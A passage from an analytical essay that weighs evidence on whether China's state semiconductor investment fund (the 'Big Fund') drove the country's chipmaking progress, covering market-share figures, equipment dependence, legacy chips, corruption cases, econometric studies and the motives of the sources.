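Kennedy writes that SMIC had 6 per cent of world foundry production in mid-2025, ranking third behind TSMC and Samsung. The accompanying chart, from the research firm Counterpoint, measures revenue instead and shows SMIC's share slipping from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 5 per cent in the second quarter. SMIC roughly held its place among the other foundries while TSMC extended its lead over all of them, its share rising from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent. Revenue share also understates SMIC's share of wafers processed, because customers pay far more for a wafer made at an advanced node.

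Chinese companies account for 4.5 per cent of world chip sales, compared with just over 50 per cent for American companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the source of this figure, assigns sales to the country where a company has its headquarters, so a chip that SMIC makes for an American designer counts as American. A processor that Huawei designs for its own phones may not count, since Huawei never sells it as a chip.

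SIA also estimates each region's share of the value added in 2024, and Kennedy reproduces the results. China's position varies enormously between activities:

| Activity | China's share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and licensed designs | 2% | United States, 66% |
| Logic chips | 6% | United States, 73% |
| Memory chips | 6% | South Korea, 63% |
| Discrete, analogue and other chips | 14% | United States, 38% |
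| Chipmaking equipment | 5% | United States, 41% |
| Materials | 20% | Taiwan, 30% |
| Wafer fabrication | 27% | China |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 28% | China |

(The study's note expands the abbreviation for the fourth row, DAO, as "design automation optimization". In SIA's reports it means discrete, analogue and other chips, which include sensors and power components.)

People can accurately cite SIA's figures in the last two rows to argue that China is a chip superpower, or those in the first two to argue that it is far behind. The 27 per cent probably overstates what Chinese companies can do, though. SIA probably counts fabrication by where it happens, so China's share would include the output of factories that SK Hynix, TSMC and Samsung have opened there. The figure also includes many older chips.

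### Dependence on foreign tools

In CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) calculated Chinese companies' share of the 2025 world market for each main type of chipmaking machine. Their share was highest in tools that polish wafers flat, at 12.6 per cent. It was 10.2 per cent in etching and cleaning, which remove material, 9.8 per cent in deposition, which adds it, and 0.2 per cent in lithography.

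The trend is mostly upward. Chinese firms' share in ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts, rose 2.8 percentage points after falling over the previous five years. Their share in deposition tools rose 2.4 points. Both were among the five largest gains by any country in fabrication tools that year. But Chinese firms lost share in every major category of tools for assembly, testing and packaging, even though China does more of that work than any other country.

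An average across these categories would be misleading because a wafer has to go through all the steps. A factory with Chinese etching machines still needs someone else's lithography machines to make a chip. The gains have some value at the frontier, because multiple patterning needs a lot of extra deposition and etching. But sales figures don't show whether a Chinese machine is good enough for 7 nm or only for much older processes.

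In September 2025 SMIC began testing a deep-ultraviolet lithography machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup. MERICS cautions that volume production can come years after testing. Even if the machine works well, it could replace only the older ASML machines that SMIC already uses, not EUV machines. It would make SMIC's 7 nm production less vulnerable to further export controls but would not make 5 nm production much easier.

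### Legacy chips

Kennedy writes that SMIC and Hua Hong are more competitive in legacy chips (28 nm and above), where their market share has risen substantially. China's total chip exports passed 1 trillion yuan for the first time in 2024, according to MERICS, but the country still imported about twice as much as it exported.

A domestic chip supply is a success for Beijing because it protects Chinese manufacturers from foreign controls, but it also threatens competitors. Kennedy reports that Chinese firms have tried to win customers by undercutting foreign prices, and warns that China's new factories could create excess capacity like that in solar panels and electric vehicles. Some overcapacity is normal in the chip business, where companies tend to build at the same time and then wait for demand to recover. But state-backed companies may keep producing through a slump that would force others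 to close.

So far the damage is hard to see in foundry revenue shares. Between early 2024 and mid-2025, the shares of two foreign foundries, Taiwan's UMC and America's GlobalFoundries, each fell by about one percentage point. SMIC's share didn't rise over that period, and TSMC made the big gain. Price cuts could be hiding a shift, since a foundry that sells more wafers at lower prices may not earn more revenue. Data on wafer volumes and prices by node would be better evidence than revenue shares.

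The CSIS study avoids this problem by judging success only by advanced chips. Legacy chips count toward rating the industry "disruptive" but not toward rating it a success. Kennedy argues that even if Chinese companies led in legacy chips, they would still be behind the industry's leaders. That is true of their technology, but a state investor might reasonably care about supply and profit too. If the high appraisal of SMNC, the mature-node chipmaker in the 2026 share swap, is even roughly right, the Big Fund has done well from a part of the industry that the "failure" label doesn't cover.

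## How much of the progress is due to the fund

The Big Fund owned shares in several of the companies that brought Chinese chipmaking closer to the frontier. But any claim that the fund worked or failed includes a guess about how those companies would have done without it.

### The case for the fund and the case against it

The case for the fund goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese chipmaking has advanced since 2014.
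2. The Big Fund financed the companies that advanced.
3. Those companies would not have advanced without the fund.
4. So the fund worked.

ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes the fund as "instrumental" in shaping the industry and phase I as an anchor for national champions.

The argument for crediting the fund assumes that Chinese chip firms advanced and that the fund backed the firms that did. The first assumption requires only absolute progress, which even Kennedy accepts, so critics can't refute it by pointing out that TSMC advanced too. The second holds for SMIC and YMTC, but Huawei is a big exception. Supporters can partly answer this by noting that SMIC made Huawei's chips.

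Most of the disagreement should be about premise 3, that the progress would not have happened without the fund, since banks, cities or stock market investors might have paid for the same factories. The best reply is that few private investors were interested in 2014 and that earlier policies had a poor record. Kennedy's 2026 study for CSIS describes joint ventures that transferred little technology and state-owned chipmakers that made limited progress on their own. This reply is fairly convincing for phase I but much less so for phase III. The premise is also stronger than it needs to be. If the fund only got SMIC to 7 nm two years sooner, that two-year gain would still be due to the fund.

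Even if a policy causes progress, it can be a bad use of money. CSIS's *Wins and Losses* (Mazzocco and Featherston, 2024) describes an economic model that simulates Chinese shipbuilding with different levels of state support. The subsidies raised China's share of the world market, but the extra lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders came to only 18 per cent of what the state spent. The five assessors don't base their judgements of the Big Fund on a model of this kind.

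The case against the fund is shorter:

1. Chinese chipmakers are still behind the leaders.
2. China has spent heavily on them.
3. So the fund failed.

Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* is an example, although its headline also mentions significant progress. Premise 1 is true of advanced logic chips. Defenders can point to flash memory, where the gap is smaller, and critics can reply that AI depends more on logic. On premise 2, much of the spending came from outside the fund, but phases I and II alone had about $48 billion, which is enough for the critics' argument.

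The main problem with the case against the fund is its unstated premise that a fund that worked would have closed the gap. Critics can appeal to Beijing's own standard. The government wanted domestic suppliers to meet 70 per cent of China's chip demand by the end of 2025, but they met only about 30 per cent, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Without the fund, however, the share might have been 15 per cent, or 29, and the critics' argument would be the same either way.

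### SMIC and YMTC

SMIC was well established long before the fund existed. The fund owned about a third of SMIC's subsidiary SMNC until a 2026 share swap, which left the fund's first two phases with about 8 per cent of SMIC. Because SMNC makes mature-node chips, that stake is better evidence that the fund added capacity than that it helped SMIC reach 7 nm. The $1.5 billion that phase II invested in SMIC may be more relevant to 7 nm.

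SMIC had other help. *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Hmaidi, 2024) calls SMIC one of the fund's "big winners" but also reports that it received 1.95 billion yuan in subsidies in 2022. Huawei was also a very motivated customer because it could no longer buy from TSMC.

The fund is also a shareholder in the flash memory maker YMTC. *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) treats YMTC as one of the fund's successes, while *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (Ho, 2025) counts it as a champion that local government nurtured in Wuhan. The fund and the local government both invested, so we can't tell from YMTC's progress which mattered more. It would help to know how large the fund's stake was and when it bought in, because a founding investor that covers half the cost of a factory has a much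 better claim to the credit than one that arrives late with 5 per cent.

### Do Huawei and Hongxin belong in the fund's record?

Huawei's employees own the company, and the Big Fund has no stake in it. MERICS nevertheless calls Huawei the "central force" in the state's effort to develop domestic chips. According to Hmaidi, a MERICS analyst, Huawei has reportedly received 215 billion yuan from the central and Shenzhen governments since 2021 to build chip factories or help others build them. That is more than the registered capital of phase II. Huawei's own investment company, Hubble, put money into 28 semiconductor businesses in 2021.

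The fund's link to Huawei's success is SMIC, whose 7 nm process Huawei used for its 2023 phone chip. The fund can therefore be given some credit for the chip's manufacturing, but not for its design, which Huawei's chip arm adapted from a server processor it had originally meant TSMC to make. Hmaidi adds that it is unclear whether the factory belonged to SMIC or Huawei. Although Huawei's success is good evidence that Chinese state support can produce results, it is rather weak evidence about the fund itself.

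Hongxin, also known as HSMC, was a Wuhan foundry that planned to make 14 nm and 7 nm chips but closed without producing any. KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips* reports that a private company and the government of Wuhan's Dongxihu district founded it in 2017. The private company promised 1.8 billion yuan for a 90 per cent stake, and the district put in 200 million for the rest. In November 2020 a district-owned company took over Hongxin, according to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021). The Big Fund was not a shareholder at the founding or at the takeover.

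ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist*, a translation of a Chinese investigation, describes the Hongxin project as a complete scam. Mazzocco and Featherston list it among the failures of Chinese chip policy and give its "initial" investment as $18.97 billion. That figure looks like the project's planned size, because Hongxin's registered capital was only 2 billion yuan, or about $309 million. The public did lose billions of yuan, but the $18.97 billion shouldn't be counted as anyone's loss, especially not the Big Fund's.

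It seems more sensible to count schemes like Hongxin, and the good companies that local governments backed in the same rush, as results of Chinese chip policy as a whole rather than of the fund. The fund may have encouraged such schemes by signalling that Beijing wanted chip factories. Over 58,000 chip-related companies started up in China in the first ten months of 2020, and national policy probably contributed to that. But the fund was only one part of the policy, and anyone who blames it for Hongxin on these grounds should also credit it with the good companies.

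### US pressure and the captive market

Kennedy writes that China's progress is "a direct result of U.S. pressure since 2018", because the pressure forced China to accelerate and expand its efforts. Those efforts include phases II and III of the fund, so the fund may still explain some of the progress even if US pressure led Beijing to spend more. China had also launched both phase I and YMTC before 2018, so the pressure Kennedy describes did not prompt either.

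Kennedy also accepts that export controls made progress much harder for China, so the extra motivation must have outweighed the added difficulty. That is plausible for companies that make chipmaking tools, but more doubtful for SMIC, which can't buy an EUV machine however motivated it is.

There is quite strong evidence that export controls helped Chinese toolmakers. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report in a CSIS article that Chinese firms supplied only 10–15 per cent of China's market for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened, but 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. Their share rose because Chinese chipmakers, who had preferred better foreign machines, could no longer count on getting them. An essay in American Affairs likewise argues that without the controls Chinese factories would have remained reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools.

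Beijing has reportedly told companies to buy domestic equipment, so part of the increase may be due to this instruction, although the export controls may have prompted it. The low share before the controls is also a poor test of the Big Fund, because phase I put only about 1 per cent of its capital into equipment. Shivakumar and colleagues link the controls to a 9.8 per cent fall in Chinese chip output in 2022, but the broad controls began only that October, so most of the fall probably had other causes.

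A larger problem is that money and a captive market may each have a larger effect when the other is present. In an invented example, a group of Chinese toolmakers would have 10 per cent of the domestic market with neither the fund nor the controls, 13 per cent with only the fund, 15 per cent with only the controls, and 35 per cent with both. The fund then adds 3 points without the controls and 20 with them, while the controls add 5 points without the fund and 22 with it. Adding the two larger figures gives 42 points, though the total increase is only 25.

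If the real figures look anything like this, there is no single answer to how much of the progress the fund caused. One can still ask how China would have done under the controls without the fund. That may be the more useful question for phase III, but it is the wrong one for phase I, whose early years came before the controls.

### Competition between cities

Ho, writing for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, thinks commentators give the Big Fund too much credit. Chinese local officials advance partly on economic performance, so each city tries to build its own chip industry, from design to packaging. Too many companies end up making similar products, which drives prices down. Cheap parts help the companies that buy them, and subsidies for phones and electric cars increase demand for chips. As output grows, manufacturers learn to produce at lower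 cost. The survivors then become national champions with central government support.

If this is right, the Big Fund may often invest after competition has already shown which companies are strongest, and its portfolio will look good partly for that reason. Ho's examples are CXMT in Hefei, YMTC in Wuhan and SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Shenzhen. CXMT and YMTC also received Big Fund money, though, and Ho doesn't estimate how they would have done with local money alone. The mechanism also seems better suited to legacy chips and memory than to 7 nm logic, where a handful of companies compete for very scarce equipment. But it does explain why China has so many state-backed producers of the same chips, which a single central fund can't explain.

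### CSET's indicators

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, CSET, 2021) uses hundreds of Chinese-language documents to study what makes such funds succeed. In theory, a guidance fund can be patient with a young technology company while profit-seeking investors impose discipline. The funds do best when their government sponsors accept some risk and let professional managers make the decisions. Many instead are run by inexperienced officials, struggle to find projects, avoid young companies and raise most of their "social capital" from other parts of the state.

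Luong and colleagues still think guidance funds are very likely better than cash handouts. A later paper, *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, offers some support. It compares cities that had relied on subsidies to different degrees before a budget reform restricted local finances. The reform pushed local governments towards venture funds, after which fewer companies entered the market, but the new entrants were of higher quality and private investment rose.

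CSET's list of indicators covers guidance funds in general, most of them much smaller than the Big Fund. Applied to the Big Fund, the main ones give a mixed result:

| Sign of improvement | How the Big Fund does |
|---|---|
| Large funds that reach their fundraising targets | Well: phase III raised more than the $40 billion expected |
| Investors unconnected to the government | Badly: phase I had no private capital, and state banks pledged a third of phase III |
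| More investment in early-stage companies | Mixed: SMIC was well established, but Piotech Jianke had almost no revenue |
| Returns above 1.5 times the capital put in | Unclear for the fund as a whole |
| More exits, and more ways to exit | Mixed: phase I is selling many stakes, but mostly in companies that have listed |
| Professional managers protected from politics | Doubtful: a management company runs the investments, but state direction is increasing |
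| Clean audits and more disclosure | Badly, given the corruption cases and patchy investment figures |

Caixin Global's *China's Big Fund III Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) reports that phase III has fewer local state investors and more centralised planning. It also identifies a conflict between investors who want returns and chipmakers that struggle to make a profit. Even the favourable SMIC share swap doesn't establish the fund's return, because the appraised price of its SMNC stake was not what the fund originally paid.

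These indicators are a reasonable check on how well a fund operates, but they don't measure additionality. Some may even look better when additionality is low. If private investors are eager to join a deal and it earns a high return, the company could probably have raised the money elsewhere. A fund that backs only companies no one else will finance may earn poor returns but have a large effect.

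### The corruption investigations

In 2022 Chinese investigators detained at least three senior executives of the fund, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2022). They also investigated Xiao Yaqing, the head of the agency in charge of industrial policy. Ding Wenwu, the fund's former president, was among those later found guilty, and Lim reports a further bribery indictment in 2024.

In a 2022 CSIS article, *China Is the Wrong Industrial Policy Model for the United States*, Kennedy blames "massive corruption" at the fund's management company for slowing China's chip drive. The Taipei Times columnist was more puzzled, because the fund had backed 23 chip companies between 2014 and 2019 and produced "one national champion after another".

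Both could be right, because a bribery case doesn't show how much the fund lost. If a manager takes 5 million yuan to approve a 1 billion yuan investment in a company that deserved it, the fund may lose very little. But if the same bribe persuades the manager to pay 1 billion yuan for shares worth 600 million, the fund loses 400 million. Estimating the losses would require knowing what the fund paid for each stake and what the stake was later worth.

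The investigations may also have done harm, because frightened managers tend to prefer safe companies, which least need a state investor. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* attributes the tighter control over phase III partly to disappointing results caused by fraud and corruption. Tighter control may reduce theft, but by CSET's reasoning it could also lead to worse investments.

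### Studies of companies that received the money

Several Chinese studies try to measure the fund's effect directly, using difference-in-differences. Suppose that companies with Big Fund money went from 10 patents a year to 30, while similar companies without it went from 8 to 18. Subtracting the second increase (10) from the first (20) gives an estimated effect of 10 extra patents a year.

*Research on the innovation incentive effect of the National Industrial Investment Fund* applies this approach to chip companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2009 to 2021, allowing for the different dates on which the fund invested. It finds a significant increase in innovation, which it attributes to easier financing and closer supervision of managers. *Corner Overtaking* finds that the fund raised companies' productivity, especially in small and poorly governed firms. *The Influence of the National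 Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund* compares AI chip patents across 268 cities from 2008 to 2021 and finds gains in both number and quality.

The abstracts describe these effects as significant but don't give their size, and a statistically significant effect can be small. Patents are also a fairly loose measure of progress, because a company can file many without improving its yield.

Selection is a more serious concern. The Big Fund presumably tried to choose good companies. In the example above, the funded companies might have reached 25 patents a year without help, because they were already about to grow quickly. The true effect would then be 5 patents, half the estimate. Matching companies by size or past output doesn't fully solve this if the fund can recognize promise that doesn't show up in the data.

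SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford research brief, reports that government funds tend to pick AI firms with less existing software output than those private investors pick, and that these firms then grow faster. The money may have made them grow, or officials may have been good at spotting firms that would have grown anyway. The same uncertainty could apply to the Big Fund. It may also have backed some weak companies for strategic reasons, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

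Studies of listed companies also leave out failures like Hongxin, which never reach the stock market. If the fund helped a company to list, such a study may miss part of that effect too. *Government Venture Capital*, a Peking University study that uses data from a large Chinese bank, finds that state investment also affects unfunded companies in the same supply chain. If a Big Fund investment helps companies in the comparison group, subtracting that group's growth understates the fund's effect.

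The results for guidance funds in general are less encouraging. Kajitani, Chen and Mitsunami (2022), in *How Do Industrial Guidance Funds Affect the Performance of Chinese Enterprises?*, compiled a list of over 3,000 funds and matched manufacturers that the funds had invested in with others. Fixed assets and equity rose significantly, but labour productivity and research spending as a share of sales did not. The increase in equity is almost automatic, since the funds were buying equity. The Big Fund may well be better than the average fund in that sample, and most of the funds had nothing to do with chips. Still, the contrast is a reason not to rely too heavily on the positive studies until someone deals convincingly with selection.

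### What the assessors want

SIA campaigned for the CHIPS Act, and large figures for Chinese support help its case for American incentives. Its 2021 paper on China appeared while Congress was deciding whether to fund the programme. Kennedy wrote his 2022 article to persuade Americans not to copy China's methods, so he naturally emphasised waste and corruption. Shivakumar and colleagues, also at CSIS, work in a programme on renewing American innovation and warn that the controls may backfire.

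The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends legislation to Congress, and its findings tend to support those recommendations. Its *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) credits planning, "massive state funding" and adaptation with overcoming China's earlier industrial policy failures. A year later, the commission attributed China's shortage of computing power largely to US controls. These views are compatible, and both give Congress reasons to act. CSET and MERICS have milder aims. CSET wants Washington to monitor guidance funds, while Hmaidi of MERICS wants Western companies and governments to know whom they are dealing with, which is a good reason to concentrate on Huawei's hidden role.

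A source's motives don't make its figures wrong. SIA's $142 billion adds up, whatever SIA hoped to achieve with it, and Kennedy's claim that the Big Fund invested over $140 billion would be mistaken even if a neutral party had made it. Motives matter more for claims about cause, because these are much harder to check. Anyone can compare an investment total with the fund's registered capital, but there is no similar test for the claim that China's progress is a "direct result" of US pressure.
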